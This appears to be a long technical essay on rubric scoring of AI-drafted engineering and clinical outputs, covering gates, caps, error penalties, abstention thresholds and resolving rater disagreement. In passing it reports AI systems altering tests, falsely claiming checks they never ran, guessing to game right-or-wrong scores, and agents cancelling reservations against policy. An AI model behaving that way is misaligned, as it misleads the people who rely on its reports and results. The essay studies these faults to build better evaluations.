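Setting the total to zero gives Draft A the same score as a blank page, which is too harsh if a competent engineer is going to redraw the trip anyway. A cap is milder because it limits the score of a draft with a serious fault without reducing it to zero.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine a weighted sum, caps and gates. Their benchmark has 100 software engineering tasks, each written by an engineer who knows the program in question. Some criteria are "blockers", and failing one limits the score to a cap $\kappa$, for example 0.60. Gates carry no weight and can only take points away. With weights that add up to 1, the score is

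$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails,} \\ \min(S, \kappa) & \text{if no gate fails but a blocker does,} \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Vrdoljak and colleagues include partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring would bunch most of the weaker models' scores near zero. They add blockers because partial credit alone would let a change score well without an essential property. They add gates for conditions that the program's maintainers would not trade for anything else. A typical gate requires that the AI has not altered the program's existing tests. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates.

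If criterion 8 is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, Draft A gets 6 out of 10 and Draft B keeps its 8. Draft B now ranks above Draft A, as it should, and Draft A's score still shows that some of it can be salvaged. But the cap hides differences between some drafts that fail the blocker. Draft A, which fails only the blocker, gets the same 6 as a draft that also fails three other criteria. A draft that fails the blocker and five others gets 4 with or without the cap.

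The developers also test the scoring before they use it, and any evaluator could do the same. The author's own solution must score exactly 1, while the unchanged program and a change that only adds a comment must both score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also have other trial solutions, including unusual but valid ones, lazy ones and cheats, which the scoring must classify correctly. For the pressure vessel, the evaluator could score the correct tree, the alternative layout, an empty page and a tree with the wrong logic gate. Scoring the alternative layout would reveal the faulty wording of criteria 7 and 8 before a real draft lost all its points because of it.

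### Severity levels

An evaluator can rate how serious each failure would be and treat every criterion at or above a chosen level as a gate, instead of choosing gates one by one. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) does this for 60 software tasks with 1,287 criteria. Its four levels are crux (the point of the task), critical (a failure makes the work unacceptable), major (a failure may make it unacceptable) and minor. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion, and a "partial" verdict counts as a miss. Of the 1,287 criteria, 374 are crux or critical.

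The AI judge gives a verdict on each criterion without seeing the levels, which a program applies afterwards. This prevents the judge from being more lenient on criteria where a failure would weigh heavily in the overall result. The researchers can also rescore old verdicts under a different rule.

Many of these gates concern what the AI reports about its own work. Of the 90 criteria on truthful reporting, 66 can fail an attempt, for instance if the AI claims a check it never ran. Heiner and colleagues compare this to a colleague's report in which one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest. Draft B would do well under such a gate because it states that the controller is missing. The same tree with the sentence "all components of the trip are included" would fail, even though its rupture frequency and gap would be unchanged.

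### Penalties for false statements

Gates and caps need somebody to decide in advance which criteria are serious. A penalty instead depends on how the draft fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. For most criteria, the possible outcomes and their values are:

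- **Met:** 1
- **Partial:** 0.5, for correct but incomplete content, and only where the criterion allows it
- **Omission:** 0
- **Error:** −0.5

The score is the average value multiplied by 100, and a negative result becomes 0.

Recording errors and omissions separately revealed a difference that a plain sum would have hidden. The models made outright errors on 48.2% of the criteria for the decision itself when they had to work out how far the cancer had spread. When they planned the initial examinations, omissions were more common than errors, at 33.4%. These failures need different safeguards, because a checklist can catch a missing examination but not a confident misreading of a scan.

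For the pressure vessel, Draft A loses half a point for the wrong logic gate, on top of the point it fails to earn. It scores 8.5 and Draft B scores 8, so the more dangerous draft still leads. With a penalty of $L$, Draft A scores $9 - L$, so Draft B leads only if $L$ is greater than 1. The floor at zero is another weakness, because further errors don't lower a score that has already reached it. An answer that meets one criterion scores 0 whether it has two errors or three.

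A harsher version gives an answer no points for the whole question if it contains any dangerous error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule and lists the dangerous errors for each medical question, such as altering a laboratory value. This gate mostly covers what an answer must not contain, so an incomplete answer can still earn points for what it gets right.

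Without a penalty, an AI system can raise its score by writing more, because extra statements may meet a criterion and can't lower the score. Zhao and colleagues found that, even with their gate, two models scored higher when asked for detailed answers than when asked for concise ones. Some of the extra content was no doubt useful, but extra pages in a safety analysis also take time to check.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

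Suppose the brief for the pressure vessel doesn't give the failure probability of the shutoff valve. An AI system can write "obtain from the manufacturer", or it can write a plausible number that has a 30% chance of being acceptable. If a criterion gives 1 for an acceptable number and 0 for anything else, the guess scores 0.3 on average and the note scores 0, and guessing would still have the higher average score if the chance were only 1%.

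*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proves that if a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, declining to answer is never a model's best choice, however unlikely its best guess is to be right. Of the ten well-known language model tests the paper examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose and train models partly by such scores, so the tests favour models that guess instead of declining to answer.

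The proposed remedy is to pick a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is greater than 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model that wants points should answer only when it is at least that sure. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, have the correct figure.

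The formula also gives the confidence threshold that an existing penalty implies. The half-point penalty in the cancer rubric implies a threshold of one third, so a model that is only 40% sure of a decision would still gain by stating it. The 4-point penalty in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of AI products that look up documents before they answer, implies a threshold of 80%.

With a threshold of 0.75, Draft A gets $9 - 3 = 6$ and Draft B gets 8. With a threshold of 0.9, Draft A gets $9 - 9 = 0$, the same as with a gate.

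These results depend on what counts as a false statement. The theory has three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". Draft B's note about the controller is a clear case of "I don't know". The unstated assumption of independent failures is not, because the draft multiplies the probabilities as if independence were certain. If the evaluator counts that as a false statement, the penalty of 3 lowers Draft B's score to 5, and Draft A leads again with 6. A fixed penalty treats the two faults as equally bad, although Draft A's logic gate distorts the rupture frequency far more, even in the plant with the shared pipe. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that its three categories ignore the size of an error. An evaluator could use a larger penalty for errors that change the result more, but would then have to estimate the damage for each criterion.

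### Whether penalties make models more careful

A penalty can rank drafts sensibly without changing what the AI system writes. It can influence the writing only if the system is given the rule. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the prompt, because the right penalty varies by use. They point out that a wrong lift capacity does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym, and that a sign that overstates the capacity is worse than a small mistake that helps a student study.

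*Why RAGs Hallucinate* does the opposite and leaves the penalty rule out of the prompt, to measure how readily the products, as sold, decline to answer. Which approach is better depends on how engineers will use the system. The evaluator should test it with a bare request for a fault tree if that is what engineers will type, but it makes sense to include the rule if the company can put it into every prompt.

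Evidence that stating the rule works is limited. When Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of the time thousands of factual questions, the models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models and found even less response to the stakes. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but their share fell by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the permission to abstain but not to the severity of a mistake. These models are far smaller than the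 ones engineers are likely to use, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models, but the same test does. An evaluator who sees many cautious notes in a draft can raise the stated penalty and check whether the number of notes goes up.

Penalties also can't prevent errors whose risk the model doesn't detect. GPT-4 used the wrong logic gate for the air-conditioning packs, contradicting its own written analysis. This looks like a slip in turning words into a diagram, and a confidence threshold would probably not have stopped it.

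A score that gives too much credit for caution can also mislead readers. Kalai and colleagues show that subtracting $t/(1-t)$ for errors and giving 0 for "I don't know" is equivalent to giving 0 for errors and $t$ points for "I don't know". Both versions rank answers in the same order, but the scores differ. With a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a fault tree containing only ten notes saying "needs expert review" scores 0 out of 10 in the first version and 7.5 out of 10 in the second. The first version is safer for scores that managers will read.

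### Reporting safety separately

All the rules so far produce a single number, and an evaluator can avoid some of their problems by reporting two results. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, score AI agents on computer tasks by the share of checklist items they satisfy. They also flag whether the agent violated any item, because a high share can hide one fatal violation. Draft A would get 90% and Draft B 80%, and both would be flagged because each misses at least one item. A flag for the logic alone would separate them, with Draft A reported as "90%, logic wrong" and Draft B as "80%, logic correct".

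Qin and colleagues' rule for missing evidence needs changing for safety work. If the judge can't tell from the record whether the agent satisfied an item, the item is left out of the total and does not count as a violation. That is fair to an agent whose record is incomplete. But if the logic gate in Draft A were illegible, leaving out criterion 8 would give the draft 9 out of 9 and no violation. A criterion that serves as a safety flag should count as failed until somebody has confirmed that it is met. Qin and colleagues do report the share of items the judge could decide, so a reader who saw 90% would at least know to ask about the undecided item.

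*HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) assesses quality and safety separately in its tests of a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone. AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 5 for quality. In another pass, they answered twelve yes-or-no questions about dangerous advice, such as giving water to an unconscious person, and had to quote the unsafe words. An answer with any such advice must score 0 or 1, however good the rest is. An answer that only says to call emergency services can score at most 2, because the user may have no signal.

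Asking about danger separately should make a judge less likely to miss a bad instruction in a fluent answer. To check, the researchers planted one dangerous instruction in each of six answers, and all four judges caught all six. The judges agreed much less on real answers. For the original model, at least one judge found dangerous advice in 16 of 41 answers, but all four did so in only 6. For the other 10, whether the override applied depended on the choice of judge. Such a disagreement can decide nearly the whole score under an override, whereas it would change a summed score by one point.

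Separate safety results can still mislead if the evaluator averages them. Zhang and colleagues marked each safety criterion in their cancer rubric as met or not met and scored safety separately from decisions. The models' overall safety averages ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, yet when judging the spread of the cancer, the typical model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of cases. The share of outputs with any violation is therefore a better figure to report than the average share of requirements met. The separate scores also showed that more detailed requests improved decisions but increased unsupported claims and safety violations. A single total could have made this look like a simple improvement.

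### Choosing the gates

With gates on criteria 7 and 8, the pressure vessel rubric ranks the two drafts in the order most engineers would probably want. But an engineer could reasonably object that a tree without the controller doesn't show how the trip fails either. If criterion 5 becomes a gate too, the same judgements from the raters give both drafts a score of 0, because the evaluator has decided that a missing component is as disqualifying as a wrong connection.

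Gates on the logic are enough for a working file that an analyst will complete. If the draft is a figure that may circulate without Draft B's note, criterion 5 should also be a gate.

The wording of the criteria can determine this choice without anyone noticing. Suppose the rubric has one criterion for each of the three routes to rupture, and the evaluator makes all three gates because these criteria describe the logic. Draft B then scores 0 because it lacks the route through the controller. The rewritten criterion 8 has the opposite effect because it tests only the components in the tree.

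Putting the gate on the result is one way to make the choice explicit. The gate could require the trip's failure probability to be within a factor of two of the correct value. Draft B's figure is 0.67 times the correct one, so it passes, while Draft A's is far outside the range and fails. With a tolerance of 5%, both fail. Setting the tolerance still takes judgement, but engineers can debate it based on how the plant will use the number. The method needs a correct value for comparison, and it can miss two errors that cancel each other out.

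Maloo ties each mandatory criterion to a specific mistake and its real consequence. He argues that people who disagree about the ideal answer can still agree that the mistake would do damage. Such agreement is a useful test for a proposed mandatory criterion, though a single author made the final selection of criteria in KWBench, and another might have chosen differently. Heiner and colleagues have a second engineer review every task. They also score many trial attempts and check whether the scores rank them as an engineer would.

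Adding gates to be safe has a cost, because raters make mistakes. If a rater wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a draft meets, and the mistakes are independent, a perfect draft loses all its points with probability

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

when there are $k$ gates. That is about 10% with two gates and 40% with ten. An all-met pass on ten criteria carries the same 40% risk. So it pays to have few gates and to check a failed one a second time before setting the score to zero.

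### How engineers judge human work

Engineers have long had to combine partial findings about human work into a decision. Carmakers use Automotive SPICE to assess how well their suppliers develop electronic systems and software. The German car industry association's quality management centre (VDA QMC) publishes it. The latest preview, *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), uses the same four-level rating scale as the international standard ISO/IEC 33020.

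| Rating | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15% |
| Partially achieved | over 15 to 50% |
| Largely achieved | over 50 to 85% |
| Fully achieved | over 85 to 100% |

Assessors use the scale to rate "process attributes", such as whether the supplier plans and monitors the work, and then convert the ratings into a capability level from 0 to 5. To reach a level, a supplier's process must largely or fully achieve the attributes of that level and fully achieve those of every level below. Although the individual grades are lenient, this strict rule means that a weakness at a low level caps the result. For example, a supplier with excellent planning and company-wide procedures stays at level 1 if it only largely achieves the basic purpose of the process.

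The same rating can be high enough for one decision and too low for another, as when the engineer and the manager have separate cut-offs. A rating of "largely achieved" on the basic purpose is enough for level 1 but not for level 2.

Counting criteria can mislead the evaluator. Draft A meets 90% of its criteria, which falls under "fully achieved", while Draft B's 80% is only "largely achieved". But the definition of "fully achieved" also rules out any significant weakness, and the wrong logic gate is clearly one. The percentage is supposed to express the assessor's judgement of how far the process achieves its aim, and a count of ten unequal criteria is a poor substitute for that judgement. Assessors can also judge differently, and VDA QMC (2026) publishes separate guidelines to make results more comparable.

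Automotive SPICE rates work processes rather than the resulting documents, so a supplier with a high capability level can still deliver a faulty fault tree. An assessment under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is closer to the decision about a draft because the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

Conditional acceptance specifies what is missing from a draft, whereas a score of 0.5 leaves the engineer to find out. An assessor could accept Draft B on condition that somebody adds the controller and justifies the assumption of independent failures. Draft A should be rejected because its main result is wrong, even though the correction takes a minute. A form for scoring AI drafts could require a written condition whenever the rater chooses conditional acceptance. A rater who can't say what would make the draft acceptable would then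 have to accept or reject it.

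## Resolving disagreement between raters

Every rule for combining criteria requires a single verdict on each criterion, but competent raters often disagree about the same draft. Suppose two engineers check Draft A against the rewritten criterion 8. One notices the AND gate in the trip and fails the draft, while the other misreads the symbol as an OR gate and passes it. If failing this criterion sets the total to zero, Draft A gets 0 from the first engineer and 10 from the second.

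Adjudication turns conflicting ratings like these into one recorded score. It works best in this order:

1. Raters score each draft separately, without knowing which AI system wrote it.
2. The evaluator measures their agreement before anyone discusses the ratings.
3. The evaluator finds out why the raters disagree.
4. Somebody settles the score, using a method chosen in advance.
5. The evaluator keeps the original ratings next to the settled score.

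### Rating separately

A rater who knows that a draft came from a well-regarded model may score it more generously, and one who has seen a colleague's score may drift towards it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, guarded against both. Two people judged 120 conversations between an AI customer-service agent and a simulated customer. They saw the company's policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not which model it was or what any automatic evaluator had decided. Hiding this information was particularly important because one of the raters was Im, who had designed the study.

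Raters can still practise together. In *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, all the raters first scored eight shared outputs and discussed the wording of the rubric, and the researchers discarded those scores. Two raters then scored each output in the real sample and submitted their forms before seeing each other's. The pairs rotated within panels of three, which makes it easier to spot a rater who regularly disagrees with both colleagues.

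Agreement figures should come from the ratings made before raters discuss a draft. If raters discuss a draft until they agree, their final ratings will always match, so the match isn't evidence that the criteria were clear.

### Finding the cause

The right remedy depends on why the raters disagree.

| Cause | Example from the pressure vessel | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One rater misreads the AND gate as an OR gate | That rater corrects the rating |
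| Missing knowledge | Only one rater knows that the relief valve and the sensor share a pipe | Both get the plant drawings and rate again |
| An unclear criterion | One rater applies "upper logic gate is AND" to the layout, the other to the logic | Rewrite the criterion and re-rate every draft on it |
| A difference of judgement | One engineer accepts different manufacturers as grounds for assuming independent failures, the other wants a study of common causes | Whoever is responsible for the plant sets the standard |

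When raters give a short reason with each rating, the cause of a disagreement is usually obvious. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), most of the larger gaps between AI and official scores had identifiable causes. The AI sometimes gave partial credit for plausible symbols where examiners gave none, or overlooked a required feature of a diagram. It also treated errors carried over from earlier steps differently from the examiners. An explicit rule in the rubric can settle how to score such errors.

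Raters can disagree even when a rubric item is clearly worded. One item in *Judging the Judges* (2026) required an answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer argued that overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini still gave it a high rating. The researchers set aside cases where GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model disagreed too much, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in more than 99% of them. Such a consistent pattern suggests that the two models differ in strictness, which rewriting the item would not fix.

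Raters also disagree more often on some criteria than on others. Rao and Callison-Burch analysed 2,793 judgements and found disagreement on 21.5% overall, but on 27.9% of those that involved assessing strengths or limitations. The rate for quantitative criteria was 36.7%, though there were only 30 such judgements.

### Rewriting a criterion

Im's two raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each conversation. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. Im had planned for disagreement, so the raters met once and rewrote the policy criterion to count an agent as compliant if its final result complied, even if it had made and corrected a mistake along the way. They then separately re-rated all 120 conversations on that criterion.

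Re-rating only the disputed cases can miss those where the old wording led both raters to the same wrong score. For example, two raters who applied the original criterion 7 to the layout would both have failed the correct tree with an OR gate at the top. Because they agreed, the tree would not be re-rated and would keep its incorrect score of 0.

After the rewrite, agreement rose from 65% to 74%, and Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that Im had chosen in advance, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. But Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31. Both raters now judged more conversations compliant, so they would have agreed more often by chance anyway. At least part of the improvement may therefore reflect a criterion that was easier to pass.

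Im did not repeat the process to reach a target level of agreement. Raters who keep meeting until their agreement looks good may just be learning to predict each other.

### Discussion to consensus

In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used discussion to resolve disagreements about a benchmark for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as aircraft engines and bearings. Pairs of specialists rated 30 of its test scenarios from 1 to 4 for realism, difficulty and correctness of the reference answer. In 7 of the 30, the two specialists' ratings differed by at least two points on one or more of these criteria.

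Those seven scenarios went through up to three steps. Each rater first reread the scenario alone, knowing the other's score. If they still disagreed, they discussed it with a third specialist present. The team then revised the scenario and rated it again, or rejected it. Six scenarios passed after revision, and the team replaced one.

The silent rereading is worth copying because it lets raters correct slips before the more persuasive one speaks. The last step is harder to copy because these specialists were rating test questions, which they were free to improve, rather than AI answers. Raters who repaired Draft A's gate and then passed the draft would be scoring their own work.

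A two-point trigger also doesn't work for yes-or-no criteria, where raters can differ by only one point. An evaluator who can't examine every disagreement could start with those on criteria that can fail the whole draft.

Discussion can raise agreement without improving the scores. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three AI models graded students' oral exams, saw each other's assessments and graded again. All three gave the same score 29% of the time before this exchange and 74% afterwards. Gemini, the most lenient, lowered its average of 16.3 out of 20 by 1.3 points. Claude raised its average of 13.0 by 0.9, and GPT-5 raised its average of 13.7 by 0.3.

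The researchers see Gemini's large change as a sign of real revision rather than compromise. But Gemini started furthest from the other two models, so a simple compromise would also have moved it most. The average across the three models was about 14.3 both before and after. Individual students may have received fairer grades, but the averages look much as they would if the models had simply compromised.

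### A senior or third rater

Another option is to let one more person decide. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025), two raters graded 237 answers to questions from a security course and 365 answers about vulnerable code, with kappas of only 0.41 and 0.42. The senior author settled their differences over the grading criteria, and the raters then divided the answers between them and scored each on a five-point scale.

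Using only one rater per answer saves a lot of work, but nobody can then see whether the raters still differ. Having two people rate a small new sample after the senior's ruling would show whether the ruling had brought them closer together.

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) used a third rater only for the largest disagreements. Two doctors each scored 360 AI responses to medical cases out of 24 points, and their totals differed on 125. For the 18 responses where they differed by 3 to 8 points, a more experienced doctor's score replaced the average of the first two. The other 107 kept the average.

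Sending only larger score differences to a third doctor was reasonable for the study's purpose, which was to compare how models did in English and Polish, and the first two doctors agreed very closely overall. The same rule would be risky for deciding whether a single answer is safe. Whether the patient needed to go to hospital was worth one point, so a disagreement about that alone would never have reached the third doctor. The wrong gate in Draft A is also worth only one point. An evaluator should choose cases for adjudication by the subject of the disagreement as well as its size.

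The third rater doesn't have to side with either of the first two. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist could give an independent answer. If one rater had answered and the other had abstained, the haematologist checked the answer instead of accepting it by default. This check is a good rule for fault trees too, because a rater who leaves a criterion blank may have seen a problem that the other missed.

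### Votes, averages and the lowest score

Three raters always produce a majority on a yes-or-no criterion, but with more options they may each choose a different one. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, three people labelled each of 3,600 items. All three chose different labels for 152 items (4.2%), and a senior researcher decided those.

Strict binary scoring can make a small difference of opinion look like a complete conflict. Suppose two engineers both find a draft's justification for assuming independent failures about half adequate. One thinks it just meets the standard and gives it 1, while the other thinks it just misses and gives it 0. With a middle grade, both would have given it 0.5.

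Averaging has the opposite fault, because it can make a serious objection look like a mild reservation. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67, the same as ratings of 4, 4 and 3, even though the rater who gave the 1 may have found an error that makes the draft unusable. If two of three raters overlook the gate in Draft A, the one who reads the diagram correctly lowers the average on criterion 8 to 0.67 and the total to 9.67 out of 10.

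Taking the lowest score preserves that rater's objection, but it also lets a careless or excessively strict rater decide the result. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise, used in a system that drafts attack trees, which resemble fault trees but have an attacker's goal at the top. Three AI raters score each item with different instructions. One is generally critical, one penalises anything unrelated to the application, and one looks for gaps and invented details. An AI verifier then starts from the middle score and either confirms it or lowers it, which requires citing a specific defect, such as a component that doesn't exist.

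Before the verifier saw their scores, the three raters had a kappa of 0.78 on the yes-or-no question of whether the system had matched an attack step to the right known technique. A judge from another model family gave higher scores than the final panel. This fits the aim of avoiding inflated scores, but stricter scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The verifier can't raise a middle score that is too low, so Leo and colleagues send the results to human experts, who can correct them in either direction, although the published scores come from the AI panel.

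### What three raters can catch

These methods differ in how they trade false passes, which accept drafts that fail the criterion, against false fails, which reject drafts that meet it. Suppose each rater passes 20% of the drafts that should fail and fails 10% of those that should pass, and that the raters' mistakes are independent.

A majority vote wrongly passes a draft if two or three raters do, which has probability

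$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104 .$$

It wrongly fails a draft with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028 .$$

Requiring all three raters to pass a draft is the same as taking the lowest score. A false pass then requires all three raters to be wrong, while one mistaken rater is enough for a false fail. If each rater independently passes a bad draft with probability 0.2 and fails a good one with probability 0.1, theரobability of a false pass is $0.2^3 = 0.008$ and the probability of a false fail is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

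| Method | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Majority of three, then a fourth rater who may only lower the score | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 27.1% |

The fourth rater in the table makes mistakes at the same rates as the others. A verifier who has to cite a defect would probably produce fewer false fails.

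Using two raters, with a third only when they disagree, gives the same results as a majority vote of three if the third rater is no better than the others. It is also cheaper, because the evaluator needs the third rater for only 32% of the drafts that should fail and 18% of those that should pass. A more expert third rater improves the results only when the first two disagree. The first two both pass $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of the bad drafts, and even a perfect third rater cannot correct these mistakes without seeing the drafts. Checking a random sample of the ratings on which the first two agreed would show how common such mistakes are.

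The best method depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many drafts are bad. If 20 of 100 drafts should fail, a majority vote of three raters gives about 2 false passes and 2 false fails. Requiring all three raters to pass a draft gives almost no false passes but about 22 false fails. The stricter rule adds roughly ten false fails for each false pass it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass is more than ten times as bad as a false fail. That is probably true for a rupture frequency that a manager will rely on, but probably not for a working file.

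A compromise is to review any output that even one rater fails, as with criteria that can set the whole score to zero. A rater who fails Draft A can point to the AND gate, and the other raters can check it in a minute.

### When mistakes are not independent

The percentages in the table depend on raters making separate mistakes. Raters who trained together may miss the same things, and a misleading diagram can fool everybody. Suppose the three raters effectively share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The false passes from requiring all three to pass then rise from 0.8% to

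$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.008 = 0.104,$$

or 10.4%, which is 13 times as many. Under a majority vote they rise from 10.4% to 15.2%.

Discussion can have the same effect. If everyone follows the most senior person, three raters are no better than one, and 20% of the bad drafts pass. But discussion can work better than any vote. At least one of three independent raters notices the fault in 99.2% of the bad drafts. If that rater can always convince the others by pointing to the fault, and the others can refute false alarms in the same way, both kinds of mistake become rare. Discussion is therefore most useful when raters first judge alone and then argue from something visible in the draft.

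Running one AI judge several times adds very little. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, it wrongly passed an estimated 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed about 2%, by the human raters' standard. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, so a majority vote of three runs would almost certainly have passed them too.

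A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of the 11. Giving it the policy document changed the type of mistake it made more than how often it was right. It then passed none of the 11, but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had found correct in every respect.

### When experts disagree on principle

Hiring better-qualified raters doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They practised with the rubric for 90 minutes, then separately rated each reply on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that reflects real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30.

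The experts disagreed most where a bad reply could do the most harm, though the difference wasn't huge. Their ratings differed by an average of 0.60 points on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points on replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

Raters agreed least on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Neither had made a mistake or misunderstood the rubric, and an average of 3 would represent neither view.

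Adding more raters may not resolve a disagreement. When the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle such conflicts, because it would make one expert give up a defensible professional position. They recommend recording which approach each rater takes and sending disputed cases to a person for closer review. They studied only one panel of three experts, though. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a rubric to rate simulated conversations involving suicide risk were generally consistent with one another. These clinicians read conversations instead of isolated replies and used a different rubric, and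 either difference could explain why they agreed more.

Part of the psychiatrists' dispute could also be turned into a yes-or-no question: does the reply say that it comes from an AI? Both would probably agree on the answer. Whether every reply must say so is a policy decision, and someone with the authority to make it should do so before rating starts.

The same approach works for the pressure vessel. Two engineers can agree that a draft's only argument for independent failures is that the manufacturers differ, and still disagree about whether that is enough. The rubric should cover what argument the draft gives, but whoever is responsible for the plant should decide whether it is enough. If raters decided by majority vote, the safety standard would depend on who happened to be rating that day.

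### Keeping the original ratings

After the second round, Im's two raters still disagreed on 62 of the 120 conversations. They resolved each disagreement in a meeting and wrote down why. Im published the original labels along with the final ones, so other researchers can recalculate the agreement or try another way of resolving the disagreements. The final labels alone would show no disagreement between the raters.

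Some disagreements may have no good resolution. Im's procedure allowed raters to leave a case unresolved, although they never did. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) also allows this and treats disagreement as a possible sign of a faulty test item or rubric. In a safety analysis, an unresolved criterion should count as not yet met, with a note about what would resolve it.

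The record for each disputed criterion should contain each rater's score and reasons, the version of the criterion, the final score, and who decided it and on what grounds. Someone who later relies on Draft A's rupture frequency can then see that two raters passed the logic and a third wrote "AND gate in the trip should be OR". The third rater's comment is more useful than the vote because the reader can check it against the diagram.

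## Comparing AI models under strict and graded scores

Once raters have settled the scores, the evaluator can compare AI models, and the scoring rule strongly affects how far apart they seem. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria. One model meets each of them with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.90, so their average scores differ by 5 percentage points. If the criteria are independent, a model that meets each one with probability $p$ meets all $n$ of them with probability

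$$p^n .$$

Suppose one model meets each criterion 95% of the time and another meets each 90% of the time. If the criteria are independent and an output must meet all $n = 20$ to pass, the better model passes $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time and the other passes $0.90^{20} \approx 12\%$. The gap between them is 5 percentage points when scored by the share of criteria met, and about 24 when scored by the pass rate.

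The graded and strict scores come from the same ratings of the same drafts. A buyer who sees graded scores of 95% and 90% may think the models are nearly equal, while one who sees strict scores of 36% and 12% will probably think the first model is much better. The better model does produce three times as many faultless drafts, but its drafts fail one criterion on average, and the weaker model's fail only two.

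### The larger gap is less certain

Suppose the evaluator tests each model on 50 artefacts. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result, and a common rule of thumb treats a gap as real if it is at least two standard errors wide. With 50 artefacts and 20 independent criteria, the average score rests on 1,000 verdicts per model, so the gap of 0.05 is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10)/1000}} \approx 4.3$$

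standard errors wide. The all-met pass rate rests on only 50 results per model, and its gap of 0.24 is

$$\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{(0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.12 \times 0.88)/50}} \approx 2.9$$

standard errors wide. The all-met rule reduces 20 verdicts to one, so a draft that fails one criterion counts the same as a draft that fails twelve.

But drafts often fail several criteria together. The wrong gate in Draft A caused it to fail three when the rubric had a separate criterion for each route to rupture. The table shows the results if the 20 criteria fall into groups and a draft always meets or fails all the criteria in a group.

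| Criteria that fail together | Average scores: gap in standard errors | All-met pass rates | All-met pass rates: gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 36% and 12% | 2.9 |
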